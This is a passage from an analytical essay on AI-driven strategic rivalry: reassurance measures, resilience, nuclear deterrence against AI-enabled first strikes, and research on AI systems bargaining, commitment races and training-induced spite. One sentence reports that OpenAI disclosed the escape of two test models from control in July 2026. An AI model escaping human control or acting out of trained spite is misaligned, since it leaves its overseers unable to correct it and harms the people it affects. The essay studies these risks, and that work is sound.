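Patell and Guest propose combining several weaker measures that don't need a technical breakthrough. Diplomacy is the easiest to start. A rival will discount private assurances because giving them requires no sacrifice, but regular meetings can show whether American aims are changing and whether the other side is considering an attack. Officials can also use the meetings to negotiate stronger commitments.

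Diplomats can point to benefits that both countries would share, such as cures for disease. Mueller thinks rewards work best when they are continuous and conditional on good behaviour. A yearly supply of AI-designed medicines, unlike a single gift, would give a rival something to lose by attacking. He also suggests that a joint AI project with American allies might reassure China even if it excluded China, because the allies could restrain Washington. But he warns that reputations change slowly, and that foreign governments believe actions over words when the two conflict.

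Developers could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into their model specifications, the documents that set out how an AI system should behave. The United States has already pledged such respect in the United Nations Charter and its 1972 communiqué with China. Officials could make the rule harder to remove by requiring a public process for changing it and auditing any version of a model that lacked it. Limits built into AI chips might prevent systems from acquiring certain abilities, but the technology could take several years to develop.

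Other measures would change American institutions. The president could appoint military leaders with a record of respecting other countries' sovereignty, though a rival might wonder how they would behave with far more power. The Pentagon guards its most sensitive weapons through Special Access Programs, and the defense secretary can waive some of the usual reports to Congress. Ending these waivers for weapons that AI helped invent would let more people object to using the weapons. It might also convince a rival that such weapons were coming.

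Congress could demand a larger role before any first strike, which Patell and Guest define as a surprise attack, nuclear or not, designed to prevent or severely limit retaliation. They warn that such a law would need careful wording. A 2014 bill would have made presidents consult Congress about combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week, but an attack by AI systems might involve no troops and end within hours. Covert action is another gap. The president must normally tell the congressional intelligence committees about it in advance, but exceptions in the law could keep most of their members uninformed indefinitely.

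A rival would also look at how presidents have treated existing limits. The Trump administration held that it did not need congressional approval to bomb Iran's nuclear facilities in 2025. Congress could pass a stricter law, but it would reassure Beijing only if Beijing believed that a president would obey it when the stakes were much higher.

### Deposits, shields and automatic penalties

If these measures proved too weak, the United States could accept limits that no great power has accepted before. Patell and Guest explore three, but think the country is very unlikely to agree to any of them today.

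An escrow arrangement would put valuable American assets in the hands of a third party, which would return them only if the United States kept its word. But a patient government could wait until it had everything back and then attack. Patell and Guest therefore propose using assets that the country can leave in escrow indefinitely and still benefit from. The United States could keep many of its AI chips in a foreign country and operate them remotely, and the host could seize or destroy them if the United States attacked anyone. American forces might try to recover the chips, but they would have to do so at the same time as they struck the rival. It is harder to determine how many chips would be enough, since the loss of them would have to outweigh the benefits of world dominance.

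"Active shields", an idea from Eric Drexler's book *Engines of Creation*, are weapons that can fire only after an enemy attacks. Nuclear weapons already have locks that prevent unauthorised use, but they restrain individual officers, not the state. A rival would need to confirm that the shields were genuine, that they made up most of the American arsenal, and that nobody was building ordinary weapons elsewhere. It would also be hard to protect the shields against deception. American officials might fake an attack to unlock them, or an enemy might hide a real one to keep them locked. A missile that disables itself on entering a rival's airspace relies only on its location, which is harder to fake, but it can't be used to retaliate while that lock holds.

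Under automatic degradation, evidence of an American first strike would trigger the loss of important American assets, perhaps by cutting power to military data centres. Similarly, under the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, United Nations sanctions would return automatically if a member reported a serious violation, unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. But sanctions return after weeks of argument, and a government can reverse them. A system fast enough to interrupt a surprise attack would leave little time to spot a mistake, and an enemy could try to fake evidence of an American strike to make the United States disable its own defences.

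### How much reassurance is enough?

Patell and Guest find that restraint is very hard to make credible if a rival is sure the United States will gain a decisive advantage and will want to use it. Even then, they think a combination of strong policies and technical breakthroughs might reassure the rival. They are much more optimistic about reassuring a rival that doubts whether such an advantage is possible, whether the United States is about to get it, or whether American leaders would use it to trample rivals.

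The earlier example shows how much these doubts matter. If being trampled is five times as bad as war, a rival that is certain the United States will get a decisive advantage holds back only if it puts the chance that the United States would misuse it at 20 percent or less. A rival that sees only a 25 percent chance of such an advantage holds back as long as it puts the chance of misuse at 80 percent or less. Diplomacy that lowered the perceived chance of misuse from 90 to 70 percent would prevent a war with the second rival but not with the first.

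Patell and Guest also point out that the promise may not have to last forever, because a rival that expects to catch up needs reassurance only until it does.

Modest measures could therefore help now, but a rival's doubts may not last. Each advance in American AI could make a decisive advantage look more likely, and the United States would have to provide stronger reassurance as it got closer to one. Mueller advises the leading country not to exaggerate the military power that AGI would bring. He admits that the US government has less influence over beliefs about that power than AI companies do, and the companies have reason to exaggerate because doing so attracts investors.

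A government known for making binding promises might also face unwelcome demands. Patell and Guest leave open how a government that had agreed to respect its rivals' sovereignty could avoid being pressed to give up much more. They also leave others to work out what restraint would require of China, which might have to reassure the United States in the same way.

### Making an attack less useful

The model of changing intentions assumes that a preventive war would stop the American project. If the project could survive, the rival might fight the war and be trampled anyway. Suppose an attack would succeed only half the time. In the example where being trampled is five times as bad as war and the American advantage is certain, the rival would then attack only if it put the chance of aggression above 40 percent, up from 20 percent. Peace therefore requires less trust when the AI industry is more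 resilient.

Mazarr makes resilience the centre of a strategy he calls Resilient Equilibrium. The United States would hide and disperse parts of its AI infrastructure, defend them against missiles and hackers, harden likely targets, and keep spare capacity so that no single loss could halt its AI work. Mueller recommends similar measures and notes that different targets need different kinds of hardening. A data centre may need protection from missiles, software from hackers, and an engineer from assassins or bribes.

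The government would have to pay for most of this in advance, and an attacker could look for whatever the government left unprotected. The size and variety of the American AI industry already make it hard to cripple. But private companies own most of it, and Mueller expects them to resist costly precautions if they don't see the need. They might recover some of the expense if, as Jackson of RAND expects, resilience also helps them through AI accidents.

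Protection is less effective at discouraging an attack when the attacker has little to lose. Suppose a cyberattack would do the rival only one hundredth as much harm as being trampled, and would have a one in ten chance of stopping the American project. It would still be worth trying if the rival put the chance of being trampled above 10 percent. Making data centres harder to destroy could therefore discourage missile strikes but not cyberattacks.

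Mazarr would also strengthen the rest of society by better protecting power grids and other infrastructure, planning for recovery from disasters, and practicing how to work when important systems fail. Because he expects AI to advance gradually, he worries less about a sudden grab for power than about a series of smaller emergencies, such as an engineered disease, an attack on infrastructure, or an AI system that escapes human control. In February 2026 he wrote that the first such emergency might come within months. The escape of OpenAI's two test models, which the company disclosed that July, fits his forecast, but it isn't evidence about how great powers would behave.

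Three other measures would support this resilience. Washington and Beijing would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and would work together against shared dangers, such as terrorists using AI to make biological weapons. The United States would gather as much intelligence as it could about AI in China and elsewhere. It would also keep investing in AI to avoid falling decisively behind, since a government that feels secure is less likely to do something desperate.

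A promise not to attack is easy to break. Root finds that cooperation depends on shared dangers, which supports Mazarr's choice to begin with them. But this finding gives less reason to expect the promise to hold if one country came to see the other as the greater danger.

Like Mazarr, Frelinger and Mueller emphasize resilience in their "AGI Rideout" strategy. The strategy aims to help the United States avoid a strategic disaster however the race develops, rather than to win or slow the race. It also aims to keep as many of the country's options open as possible in a world with advanced AI. To do this, the United States would make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter an adversary's new AI-enabled weapons. A country that can cope with those weapons has less reason to panic when a rival moves ahead.

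### Borrowing from the Cold War

Frelinger and Mueller draw on the developments that stabilised the nuclear rivalry between the United States and the Soviet Union. Mazarr singles out the secure second strike, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after suffering a first strike. He wants the United States to remain able to retaliate in many different ways, so that no rival could expect to get away with an attack prompted by superintelligence.

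The comparison works better for weapons than for AI projects. A missile submarine that survived an attack could punish the attacker, but in peacetime it didn't bring its owner closer to being able to win a nuclear war without retaliation. An AI project that survives an attack can go on to produce the advantage the rival fears. Protecting the project shows the rival that a first strike would fail, but the rival still has its reason for considering one. Resilience is therefore more reassuring if AI progresses as gradually as Mazarr expects. If one country might suddenly gain control over all the others, a well-protected project could be what a rival fears most.

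### When protection looks like preparation

Hendrycks and Khoja defend MAIM, but their advice not to protect AI projects too heavily follows from this fear. Mueller also accepts that a state can't maximize both the protection that deters attack and the vulnerability that reassures rivals.

Hardening could even make an attack more likely. Suppose again that being trampled would be five times as bad as war, so the rival attacks if the chance of trampling multiplied by the attack's chance of success is more than 20 percent. At first the rival puts the chance of trampling at 20 percent and the attack's chance of success at 90 percent. The product is 18 percent, so it holds back. The United States then moves its data centres underground, which cuts the attack's chance of success to 50 percent. But the rival takes the move as a sign of aggression and raises its estimate of the chance of trampling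 to 50 percent. The product is now 25 percent, so it attacks.

Mazarr's proposal has a similar problem with secrecy. He wants the United States to hide parts of its AI infrastructure and to know as much as possible about China's. If China followed the same advice, both countries would know less about each other and might fear the worst. Openness is also risky, because a rival that learns enough about a project to stop worrying may also learn where to strike it or how to copy it.

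Governments can ease this conflict by choosing carefully what to reveal. Large data centres are hard to conceal from satellites, so admitting where they are gives away little. A government could also publish the rules its armed forces must follow when they use AI, while keeping secret the weaknesses in its software and the locations of its models' backup copies. These disclosures would not satisfy a rival that wanted proof of what the systems could do. Foreclosure guarantees would require that proof, which makes them the hardest form of restraint to combine with secrecy.

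Some measures create little tension between the two aims. Spare generators and backup data centres help a country recover without giving it new ways to attack, and Mueller thinks being able to identify the source of a cyberattack is desirable under every strategy. Keeping chips abroad is more awkward, because for resilience they should be in a friendly country that would protect them, but for escrow they should be in one that would destroy them if the United States broke its word. The countermeasures that Frelinger and Mueller want could also alarm a rival if they weakened the forces it relies on to deter attack.

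A rival that sees new defences being built may decide to strike before they are finished, by the same reasoning that leads a declining state to attack a rising one. The United States could reduce this risk by adding protection early and gradually, while a decisive advantage still seemed distant. But companies and taxpayers have the least reason to pay for protection at that stage.

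## Relying on nuclear deterrence

Plans to race, sabotage, negotiate limits or show restraint mostly respond to the fear that AI could put one great power at another's mercy. James Fearon thinks this fear is exaggerated as long as both powers have well-protected nuclear weapons. In *One Does Not Simply Dismiss the Nuclear Revolution*, his chapter of the 2025 collection by Kreps and colleagues, he argues that a country could build AGI or even superintelligence first and still be unable to conquer a rival that can destroy its cities. If he is right, the larger danger is that governments panic, and they have much less reason to rush their own AI projects or attack anyone else's.

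### Why conquest became so dangerous

Fearon, following the strategist Thomas Schelling, puts more weight on how states can use nuclear weapons than on how destructive they are. A nuclear power can destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army, so an invader with far better drones and factories could win every battle and still have its capital destroyed.

North Korea has less than half of South Korea's population and about 7 percent of America's. Before 1945, such a state would have been almost helpless against a determined great power unless it had a strong ally. Fearon thinks North Korea's nuclear weapons now make it quite secure against invasion, and notes that it has kept them despite American superiority. Nuclear weapons can't explain all of its security, because it can also bombard Seoul with conventional missiles, and it survived for half a century before it tested a nuclear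 weapon. But the example does show that greater wealth gives a state little advantage against one that can do this much damage.

Fearon compares a conflict between states without nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins. A crisis between nuclear powers is more like an auction in which they bid by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. Suppose a government that stands firm will get its way unless nuclear war breaks out. Let S be what it gains by getting its way instead of giving in, L the extra harm of a nuclear war compared with giving in, and r the chance that standing firm leads to that war. It should stand firm if

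r < S / (S + L).

An attacker that would gain 1 from conquest and lose 99 in a nuclear war has a limit of 1 percent. If a defender considers conquest half as bad as nuclear war, S and L are equal, and its limit is 50 percent. The formula doesn't include either side's economy or number of tanks, so an AI lead that improved only those would not change the result.

By this reasoning, nuclear weapons protect a state's survival much better than its other interests. Fearon expects the risk of nuclear war to be highest over places both sides care about intensely, such as Berlin, Cuba, Kashmir and Taiwan. He also accepts that AI could help a country seize territory from a state without nuclear weapons, or less important territory from a state that has them. For example, better targeting could help China disable American forces in the western Pacific early in an attack on Taiwan. He guesses that AI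 will favour defenders overall in conventional war, because attackers have to expose themselves as they cross ground. Countries with neither nuclear weapons nor a nuclear ally would still have good reason to fear a neighbour's AI lead.

### What AI would have to do

Fearon objects to arguments that assume superintelligence can do anything anyone imagines, which would mean no weapon is safe from it. He calls this way of arguing "Calvinball", after a game in the comic strip *Calvin and Hobbes* whose players make up the rules as they go along. He proposes that AI can't break the laws of physics, predict which route a general will choose by tossing a coin in private, or know all the details that decide how a complicated military operation will turn out. Even a brilliant weapon design has to go through factories, training and thousands of small decisions by people who disagree with one another.

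Within those limits, AI could undo nuclear deterrence in two main ways. It could enable a disarming first strike, which destroys all of a rival's nuclear weapons before the rival can use them, or it could provide a near-perfect defence against any weapons the rival launches. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, examined both in a 2025 *Foreign Affairs* essay, "The End of Mutual Assured Destruction?", and in a later interview with 80,000 Hours. Like Fearon, they think deterrence will probably survive, but they take the possibility of a sudden breakthrough more seriously than he does.

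### Finding submarines and mobile launchers

Missile submarines are the hardest weapons to find. They can stay submerged for months in tens of millions of square miles of noisy ocean, and seawater blocks radar. Nuclear submarines are so quiet that they have collided with each other. AI might find them by combining faint signals from sonar, magnetic sensors, underwater drones and satellites that scan the surface for wakes. Winter-Levy doubts this would be enough. The drones have limited endurance, a network covering the oceans would need sensors in waters that rivals control, and a defender can jam signals or play recordings of a submarine to create false targets. He cites Tom Stefanick, a specialist who expects missile submarines to remain reliable for at least 20 years.

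In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026), Govind Pimpale of the Foundation for American Innovation takes the opposite view. He thinks high costs have protected submarines more than physics has. If AI made satellites much cheaper, the leading country could launch enough of them to scan the oceans with radar and lasers, then use underwater drones to follow any submarines they found. He acknowledges that these methods have limits. Radar detects the wakes of moving submarines only under certain conditions, and lasers need clear weather and reach only about 200 metres down.

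Launchers mounted on trucks, which Russia and China use, look more vulnerable. American agencies probably already collect more images and signals than their analysts can examine, and AI is good at finding patterns in large amounts of data. If AI narrowed the search to a small enough area, an attacker could cover that area with nuclear weapons without knowing exactly where each truck was. But the defender has cheap ways to respond that don't require matching the attacker's AI, such as putting netting over roads, building decoys and moving the launchers more often.

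An attacker would also have to find nearly every target at once, because a single submarine may carry as many as 200 warheads, as Winter-Levy notes. If a strike had to destroy 100 separate targets, with an independent 99 percent chance of success against each, the chance of destroying all 100 would be only about 37 percent. To raise it to 90 percent, the attacker would need about a 99.9 percent chance against each. In practice, failures would probably be related, which makes the outcome harder to predict. A breakthrough in detection might expose a whole fleet, but one mistaken assumption about decoys could ruin the whole attack. Fearon stresses that the attacker couldn't try the attack first to find out what would happen.

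A defender that started to lose confidence in its submarines could move them to inland lakes. Fearon passes on a suggestion from his colleague Andrew Lim that if submarines could no longer hide in the oceans, the United States, Russia and China could put their missile submarines in Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai, out of reach of enemy navies.

### Is the search impossible to compute?

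Edward Geist, a researcher at RAND, goes further in his 2023 book *Deterrence Under Uncertainty*, arguing that no computer, however powerful, can be relied on to combine sensor data well enough to guarantee a disarming strike. Herbert Lin of Stanford explains the argument in *More Data Is Not the Answer* (2025), a review of the book.

Sensors break and enemies plant false information, so analysts need some theory of which data to ignore. They can't get that theory from the data alone, because any data they used to check it might be wrong too.

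Geist's other argument comes from the theory of computation. Suppose analysts have 50 faint contacts, each of which could be a launcher or a decoy. There are 2⁵⁰ possible combinations, or about a million billion, and ten more contacts would multiply that number by about 1,000. More data can rule out some combinations, but each new piece has to be checked against the others. For some problems of this kind, the time needed in the hardest cases grows faster than any realistic increase in computing power. A strike plan could therefore take too long to compute to be useful, since the launchers will have moved within hours.

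A problem with a huge number of combinations isn't necessarily hard. Navigation software, for example, picks a good route from a vast number of options in seconds. Lin also points out that Geist's result applies to the worst case, and that the situations commanders face may be easier. A computer can often find an approximate answer quickly even when it can't find the best one.

Both points help an ordinary battlefield commander more than they help someone planning a disarming strike. Suppose the best possible search would find all 100 launchers. A method guaranteed to do at least half as well is guaranteed to find only 50. It might do much better in practice, but the planner couldn't count on that. The defender also knows its own forces better than the attacker does, and can use decoys and other deception to make the problem as hard as possible. Geist expects AI to be especially useful for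 this kind of deception.

Geist's argument is a good reason to doubt that more sensors and faster computers will eventually expose every weapon, but it doesn't prove that any particular country's weapons are safe. From the 1960s to the 1980s, the US Navy was often good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisier than American ones and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the open ocean. Submarines are also easier to find if their patrol plans have been stolen. Winter-Levy agrees that the technical problems are very hard, but he doesn't go as far as Geist.

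Other specialists have been more worried. Lin's review quotes Rose Gottemoeller, a former American arms control negotiator, who warned in 2021 that widespread sensors and analysis of large data sets were making even mobile missiles and submarines vulnerable. Paul Bracken and James Johnson have made similar predictions. But such predictions have been too confident before. In 1996 the head of the US Air Force predicted that by about 2025 it would be possible to find and target anything that moved on the earth's surface.

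### Disabling command systems

An attacker might instead try to stop a rival's leaders from ordering retaliation. Nuclear command systems detect attacks, help leaders decide how to respond and carry their orders to the forces. Winter-Levy considers cyberattacks the most plausible way for AI to disrupt these systems, though he finds it hard to judge how well their defences would hold.

American nuclear command and control consists of more than 150 separate systems. Some countries have command bunkers about 700 metres underground, deep enough to survive a direct hit from a large nuclear weapon. A cyberattacker would probably have to stay inside the networks undetected for a long time, and discovery could start a crisis. The attacker also couldn't test its software on the real target.

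Even a successful cyberattack might only delay retaliation. British submarines carry a letter from the prime minister that may contain orders to retaliate if Britain has been destroyed. The Soviet Union built a system known as Dead Hand to trigger retaliation if its leaders were killed. These arrangements make a disarming strike less attractive, but they also somewhat reduce human control over nuclear launches. Fearon favors separating command systems more strictly from outside networks, and he points out that an attacker who disabled communications would still have to destroy the weapons before the defender restored communications.

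A delay could still help an attacker who was ready to strike at once. Pimpale thinks AI is unlikely to take over a rival's warning systems, but could find enough flaws to confuse them or make officers doubt what they see. A government that plans to launch its missiles before enemy warheads land has only minutes to decide, so even brief confusion might spare the attacker some of those missiles.

### Building a near-perfect shield

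A missile defence system has less than half an hour to detect a launch from Russia or China, track missiles travelling at about 20 times the speed of sound and destroy them. Winter-Levy says American officials have discussed spending around 3.5 trillion dollars over 20 years on a system that might stop North Korea's long-range missiles but not Russia's. AI could improve tracking and help tell warheads from decoys, but it would have to learn what decoys look like from data that rivals have strong reasons to hide or falsify.

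Pimpale again expects falling costs to change the result, this time in favor of missile defense. If an interceptor costs 10 million dollars and a missile costs 1 million, the attacker can afford to add more missiles than the defender can stop. If AI cut the price of an interceptor to 100,000 dollars and the rival's missiles still cost 1 million, the defender would have the advantage. The country with the AI lead could then put tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit. The United States abandoned that idea after the 1980s because of its cost, but has taken it up again in its Golden Dome project. Pimpale thinks AI could make military hardware ten times cheaper to develop and produce by the mid-2030s.

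Pimpale cites the accounts of two rocket companies as evidence, but they support a smaller fall in costs than his argument requires. Research and development make up 28 to 48 percent of spending at Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, and administration makes up another 21 to 22 percent. If AI did all of that work for free, the companies would still have to pay for production, which is 31 to 51 percent of their current spending, so their total costs would fall by a factor of only two or three. Pimpale also expects production to become cheaper, partly because components such as the sensors that satellites use to orient themselves cost far more than their materials. But making an interceptor as cheap as a missile would take a tenfold reduction, and his example assumes a hundredfold one.

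Decoys would reduce the defence's cost advantage. If every missile released nine cheap decoys that couldn't be told apart from the warhead, the defence would need ten interceptors per missile. At 100,000 dollars each, they would cost as much as the missile itself, and the advantage in Pimpale's example would almost disappear. Interceptors in orbit could avoid this problem only if they reached the missile before it released the decoys.

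A rival could also stop relying on ballistic missiles. Hypersonic missiles can change course in flight, which makes a near-perfect shield harder to build. Even a perfect missile shield would not stop Poseidon, a very long-range, nuclear-powered torpedo that Russia is developing. It also would not stop weapons hidden near their targets in advance, which Fearon thinks a worried government might resort to. But a rival left with only these weapons might have fewer and slower ways to retaliate.

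These obstacles affect whether AI could give one country a decisive strategic advantage. Patell and Guest, citing a forthcoming study by Coates among others, note that the country would have to reduce the harm it expected from retaliation to a level it could bear, which requires meeting many difficult technical conditions at once. Coates concludes that sole possession of powerful AI is unlikely to be enough. However, an advantage well short of decisive could still frighten a rival.

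### When a partial advantage is dangerous

Suppose a country has 300 warheads that it could use to retaliate. The table shows how many would reach their targets, on average, depending on how effective the attacker's first strike and missile defence are.

| Warheads before the attack | Destroyed by the first strike | Share of the rest stopped by defences | Warheads that arrive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 90% | None | 30 |
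| 300 | 90% | 80% | 6 |
| 300 | 99% | 80% | 0.6 |
| 1,500 | 90% | 80% | 30 |

Even in the table's third row, there is about a 45 percent chance that at least one warhead arrives, if each warhead's fate is independent. Many academic strategists think any result like those in the table would deter a sane government. American policy has long followed a different view, known as damage limitation, which treats losing two cities as very different from losing twenty. On that view, a better first-strike capability is worth having even if far from perfect, because it makes American threats more believable. Winter-Levy considers how much damage is acceptable to be a political question, so better technology can't settle it.

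The bottom row shows how a partial advantage can lead to an arms race. If defences stop 80 percent of the warheads that survive, the threatened country needs five times as many to retaliate as heavily as before. Fearon thinks American missile defence has already had a similar effect, since Russian concern about it seems to have contributed to the development of Poseidon.

Other responses could cause accidents. Governments might drive their mobile launchers faster, cut back communications that an enemy could intercept, or let lower-ranking officers order a launch. Pimpale expects countries to begin making such changes before anyone has built the systems they fear, which is consistent with Mueller's warning that leaders act on what they believe about AI, whether or not they are right. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, argues that states more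 confident in their ability to retaliate are less likely to use AI dangerously in their own nuclear forces.

A partial advantage also makes it more tempting to strike first in a crisis. Suppose a government expects to lose 60 cities if its enemy attacks first, and 54 if it attacks first. A government that cared only about limiting the damage would attack only if it thought the chance of an enemy attack was above 90 percent. If AI reduced its losses from attacking first to 6 cities, any chance above 10 percent would be enough. The enemy could make the same calculation and know that the government was making it. Fearon thinks this mutual fear is more likely to start a nuclear war than a plan to disarm a rival in peacetime.

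Pimpale is less sure that leaders would hold back in peacetime. He argues that very accurate missiles could carry much smaller warheads, so a disarming strike might kill tens of thousands of people instead of tens of millions. If so, moral objections to using nuclear weapons might restrain leaders less. Winter-Levy and Lalwani reply that a president would still have to risk American cities on an AI system's assessment that it had found every Chinese nuclear weapon. They also note that the United States did not use its brief monopoly on nuclear weapons to attack the Soviet Union.

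### How quickly rivals can adapt

Most of the defender's options take time. New submarines take years to build, and even decoys and backup communications need money and training. For Winter-Levy, the main question is therefore whether AI improves an attacker's abilities faster than rivals can protect their weapons. If AI went from below human ability to far above it within months, some rivals might be exposed for a while. The attacker's armed forces would still need to test the new methods and learn to use them, but nobody knows how much time that would give the defender.

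Other countries would see thousands of new satellites or interceptors going up and could start to respond, but they might not notice if the United States began using a much better AI system to analyse data it already collected. Software for finding launchers and submarines is therefore more worrying than a missile shield, even though a shield attracts more attention.

Fearon thinks the right response is to make retaliatory forces harder to destroy, which he considers cheaper and safer than trying to win an AI race at any cost. Lalwani recommends that governments check their nuclear systems for flaws that AI could exploit, bring AI specialists into nuclear planning and avoid careless talk of racing to build a wonder weapon. Pimpale considers a treaty limiting satellites, interceptors or the computing power used for military research, but doubts that the leading country would have any reason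 to sign. It would have a reason if it feared a preventive attack, and Patell and Guest think it should fear one.

### Evidence that would change minds

Finding one submarine or shooting down one test missile would settle little, because Fearon, Winter-Levy and Lalwani would not be surprised by either. A navy could learn much more by using the best available AI to track all its own submarines at once for several months, while the crews did everything they could to escape. If it never lost track of one, Fearon's confidence in submarines would be hard to defend. The equivalent for missile defence would be a system that repeatedly stopped large attacks containing decoys its designers had never seen, at a lower cost than the attacker's missiles and decoys. Fearon would have most reason to change his mind if mobile launchers also failed a similar test, because a country with several kinds of weapon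 can survive losing one.

The same exercises could weaken Pimpale's case if cheap decoys and route changes kept defeating better sensors. His argument about cost is easier for outsiders to check. The United States plans to launch the first satellite in a new radar constellation in 2028. If AI took over most of the engineering and later satellites of the same quality still cost about as much as the early ones, he would have little reason to expect a network large enough to watch every ocean.

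## Building AI systems that bargain without fighting

Governments and companies may in future leave much of their bargaining to AI systems that negotiate, make threats and even fight on their behalf. The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), a research organisation, wants to prevent disastrous conflicts between such systems. Its researchers argue that these conflicts could happen even if every system served its owner faithfully, so developers need to consider how AI systems bargain as well as whether they obey.

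### Why obedient systems could still fight

An AI system that shared its owner's values perfectly could still risk a conflict that both sides regard as a catastrophe. *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* (Torges, 2021) compares such systems to the American and Soviet governments during the Cuban Missile Crisis, which came close to total nuclear war even though both regarded it as a catastrophe and each would probably have preferred complete surrender.

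Greater intelligence might not prevent conflict, because some disagreements have no single correct answer. Suppose one system offers its rival 35 percent of a disputed territory and considers this fair, but the rival has committed to refusing anything below 45 percent so that nobody can exploit it. They fight, although both would have preferred the offered split to war. Two systems can also start with different beliefs about each other, and one may think its threat is convincing while the other takes it for a bluff.

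People differ in similar ways. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money, and neither gets anything if the other refuses. Torges cites a 2005 study in which average offers ranged from 25 to 57 percent across 15 small-scale societies, while averages among Western university students were usually 42 to 48 percent. There is also some evidence that people cooperate less with members of other cultures, but he considers it weak because distrust of strangers could explain it.

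AI systems that train together are likely to learn to reach agreements, since failing to do so lowers their rewards. Systems trained separately by rival developers don't get this practice. Their owners could tell them to agree on a standard of fairness before negotiating, but each standard would favour one side, so the systems would have to bargain over the standard too. Training might also have given them commitments they could no longer abandon.

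Torges therefore thinks today's developers are better placed to solve the problem than the systems they will build. Developers don't know which bargaining rules would favour them, so they have less to argue about, and most people would rather avoid a catastrophe than hold out for a slightly better deal. But this ignorance will fade as developers learn what their systems can do. It also helps governments less than companies, because a government that claims an island already knows which rules would award it the island.

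### Compatible systems or a joint one

Developers could make separate systems bargain in compatible ways by agreeing on the situations and rewards they use in training, or by giving all their systems the same bargaining component. They can't simply write the same rules into each system, because systems built with current methods learn their own rules during training. Alternatively, developers could build a single system together, through a joint project or a merger, so that there would be no rival systems to fight each other.

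Torges thinks a joint system would be better for the world, but sees some weak reasons for developers to prefer separate systems. A joint system between the United States and China would require much more trust. Compatible systems might let each country reveal how it trained its AI to bargain while keeping other methods secret.

Either solution leaves the developers with their own bargaining problem. Torges compares them to two friends who want to attend a concert together but prefer different composers. If one friend buys a ticket first and tells the other, they will end up at the same concert. If both choose at once, they may miss each other. If they go to concerts every week, one may stay away for a while to get a concert they like better later.

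A close race resembles the case in which both developers choose at the same time. In this simple model, coordination is almost certain only if one developer is clearly ahead. That developer might gain a decisive strategic advantage anyway, so coordination would be most likely when it was least needed. Developers could also make their systems compatible by fixing products that interacted badly, but only if AI advanced slowly enough for them to learn from early failures.

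### Which causes of war would remain?

Very capable AI systems might overcome some of the problems that lead human governments to war. *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* (Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni, 2022) suggests that two systems with private information could make copies of themselves and let the copies inspect each other. The copies would report only what was needed to reach a deal. A system could then prove how strong its forces were without revealing how its secret weapons worked.

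Capable systems might also hold Powell's peaceful lottery by simulating the war instead of fighting it. *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (Clifton, 2020) develops this example. Suppose A and B dispute a territory worth 10 to each, A has a 60 percent chance of winning a war, and each side would lose 2 from the fighting itself. War is then worth 6 − 2 = 4 to A and 4 − 2 = 2 to B. If they let a simulator that both trust decide who gets the territory, the simulated war is worth 6 to A and 4 to B.

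The loser would still have to hand over the territory. The two systems could make sure of this by jointly building a successor whose only goal was to carry out their agreement, then giving it control of the territory.

Clifton and colleagues give three reasons why such solutions might fail. Early systems might be able to start a destructive war before they could inspect each other or design a successor. A system that took time to make itself more transparent might fall behind its rivals. And some facts, such as how long a complex society would keep fighting, may be too hard to compute or prove. The first two reasons apply mainly to the early years of advanced AI.

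Some systems might not want to avoid conflict. If developers reward a system for scoring higher than its opponents, it can benefit from harming them even when this lowers its own score. Training could therefore produce a kind of spite. A spiteful system would see fighting as less bad, so it would prefer a narrower range of deals to war.

### Programs that read each other

Software has an advantage over governments in making promises, because a rival can sometimes read its code. The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz showed in 2004 how this could produce cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma played only once. A version of Clifton's agenda published by the Effective Altruism Foundation includes his solution.

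Suppose two players each lose 1 if both cooperate and 2 if both defect. If only one defects, it loses nothing and the other loses 3. Each player submits a program that can read the other's program before choosing. Both submit the same program, which cooperates if the other program is identical to it and otherwise defects. Each player then loses 1. A player who submitted anything else would face defection and lose at least 2, so neither has a reason to change its program. The players can cooperate this way without a court or any future dealings with each other.

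This version is fragile, since two programs that behave identically will defect against each other if their text differs by one character. Reading a program is also not enough if its owner can ignore its output. In the agenda's example, two robots must each press a button to cooperate or defect. Even after reading the other's code, one robot may not know whether that code controls the other's hand. With today's AI systems, reading the billions of numbers inside a model doesn't even show how it will bargain.

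Even if the commitment problem were completely solved, agents would still have to choose which deal to commit to. If two agents can make their promises depend on each other's and have a shared way to draw lots, they can sustain any efficient deal that gives each more than it could guarantee itself alone. There may be many such deals, and each agent has a reason to commit to its favorite before the other commits.

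### The race to commit

In the game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other. In Clifton's version, a driver who keeps going while the other swerves gains 1, and the one who swerves loses 1. If both swerve, neither gains or loses anything, and if they crash, each loses 10. A driver who visibly throws the steering wheel out of the window wins, because the other would rather lose 1 than 10.

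The danger is that both drivers may throw out their steering wheels at once. Let p be the chance that the other driver does so. Throwing yours out is worth (1 − p) − 10p on average, and swerving is worth −p, so throwing it out is better if p is below 10 percent. If both drivers put the chance at 5 percent, both throw out their wheels and crash. Each reasoned correctly from that estimate but underestimated how similarly the other would reason.

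AI systems could make the same mistake faster. In CLR's example, two systems each lock a successor into demanding 60 percent of some resource, and neither can verify the other's commitment until shortly afterward, when their demands already total 120 percent. Each could promise to back down if the demands proved incompatible, but a rival that knew this would demand more.

Transparency can help prevent conflict, since a country that watches its rival closely may notice the rival building a doomsday device in time to object. But transparency also makes commitments more useful as threats. In a game of chicken, a driver has little reason to throw out the steering wheel if the other driver can't see that it's gone.

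Clifton suggests a more careful commitment, in which an agent will carry out its threat only if the other refuses a particular split of the prize. The agents avoid the crash if they use the same rule to choose the split, but may not if their rules differ. They may also disagree about whether the deal is an improvement. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, point out that each player in Chicken may expect the other to swerve. In Clifton's version of the game, each would then expect to gain 1, so both would see a coin toss to decide who swerves, worth 0 on average, as a loss.

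### Threats that destroy nothing

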